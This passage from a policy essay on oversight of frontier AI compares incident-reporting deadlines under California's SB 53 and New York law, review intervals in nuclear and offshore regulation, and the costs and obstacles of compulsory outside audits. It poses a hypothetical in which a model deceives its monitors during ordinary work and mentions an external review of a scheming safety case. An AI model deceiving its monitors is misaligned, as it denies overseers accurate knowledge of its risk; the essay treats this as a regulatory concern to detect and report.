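If the company decides on 31 March that the increase in risk is not "significant", it does not have to publish an analysis. Its next Risk Report may also omit the model, unless the company is using it for large-scale autonomous research. The summary to California might then be the only notice anyone outside the company receives before 2028, and the office could notice the jump only if the company had assessed it and described it clearly.

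An incident would bring quicker notice. Suppose that on 10 April the company discovers that the model has deceived its monitors during ordinary work, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This is a critical safety incident under SB 53, so the company must report it to California's office by 25 April. If New York classes it the same way, the company must report it to New York's office by 13 April. The fastest legal deadlines therefore depend on incidents, which are a lagging indicator of risk. A model that becomes twice as capable and behaves well triggers neither report, even if its new capabilities invalidate every inability argument the company has made.

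### Reviews every five or ten years

Older industries also review their safety cases on a schedule, but at much longer intervals. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends a safety review of a nuclear plant about every ten years, and EU law requires one at least every ten years. Britain's 2015 safety case regulations for offshore oil and gas require operators to review each installation's case thoroughly at least every five years.

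These intervals are meant for systems that change slowly. A reactor's parts age and operators replace equipment, but the plant does not acquire new abilities by itself. If an AI developer's models doubled in ability every four months, they would double 15 times in five years, an increase of more than 30,000 times.

The offshore rules for changes between reviews are more useful to copy. An operator needs the regulator's acceptance before a material change to its safety case takes effect, and the regulator can also order a review. Like an AI company, the operator first decides for itself whether a change is material, but inspectors visit the installation and may disagree.

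Nuclear reviewers also compare an old plant with current standards, not only with the standards it met when it opened. An AI reviewer could do the same by using this year's elicitation methods to retest a model from last year that customers still use.

### Whether to make outside checks compulsory

The Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53 says that governments may lock in poor rules if they act early, but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. In *Trust but Verify*, the report of a group led by Scott Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) favour letting companies design their own safety practices while public bodies check the results. They regard SB 53 as a first step and want California to expand its capacity for evaluation and ensure that it gets enough information about serious incidents.

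The argument for legally requiring companies to give outsiders access is that a company can limit voluntary access however it chooses. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress called Anthropic's unwillingness to provide information they had requested about three incidents "deeply concerning". The letter gives only their side, but a company with a legal duty to answer could not end the dispute by refusing. Anthropic's own policy suggests that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are adequate.

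Anthropic and other companies have already pledged, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. The accord is voluntary, so its value will depend on the standards that follow and on what the companies let the auditors see.

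For companies of this size, cost is the weakest objection to outside review. The outside review of DeepMind's scheming case took about four person-months. At that rate, reviewing a Risk Report with three such arguments would take 12 person-months, and three reports a year would need three full-time reviewers. If each reviewer cost $500,000 a year (an illustrative figure), the total would be $1.5 million, or 0.3 per cent of the $500 million in revenue at which the California and New York laws apply. A review with deep access would take more work. Delaying a release could cost far more than the reviewers, which is a reason to begin the review before the company has set a release date.

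Secrecy is a stronger objection to outside checks, because Anthropic's worry that published details would speed up other developers is partly about safety. Faster rivals would also use up their safety margins sooner. But developers could still show a regulator the evidence without publishing it. The EU code already provides for fuller reports to the AI Office than to the public. The regulator would need security good enough to protect what it receives.

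The most serious practical problem is a shortage of qualified reviewers. Six companies would need about 18 by the same calculation, each with the skills that AI companies hire for and no financial interest in the company under review. The Carnegie report's list of contributors shows how hard such people are to find. One member of the writing group has since moved to Anthropic, an adviser has moved to OpenAI, and another writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports. The EU code excuses a company from using outside evaluators if it has searched properly and found no qualified ones. A law without such an exception could halt releases for lack of reviewers, but the exception gives companies less reason to help train more.

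A government could start by requiring each developer to notify the regulator privately whenever an internal model exceeds the last reviewed model by more than a fixed amount on a capability measure agreed in advance. The notice might be due within ten days. This would require few reviewers because the regulator would send them only to those cases. The measure would miss some dangers and would need replacing as models improved, but developers could no longer delay the notice by debating whether an increase was significant. In the imagined case, the regulator would have been notified by 11 March if the company had tested the model before its researchers started using it.
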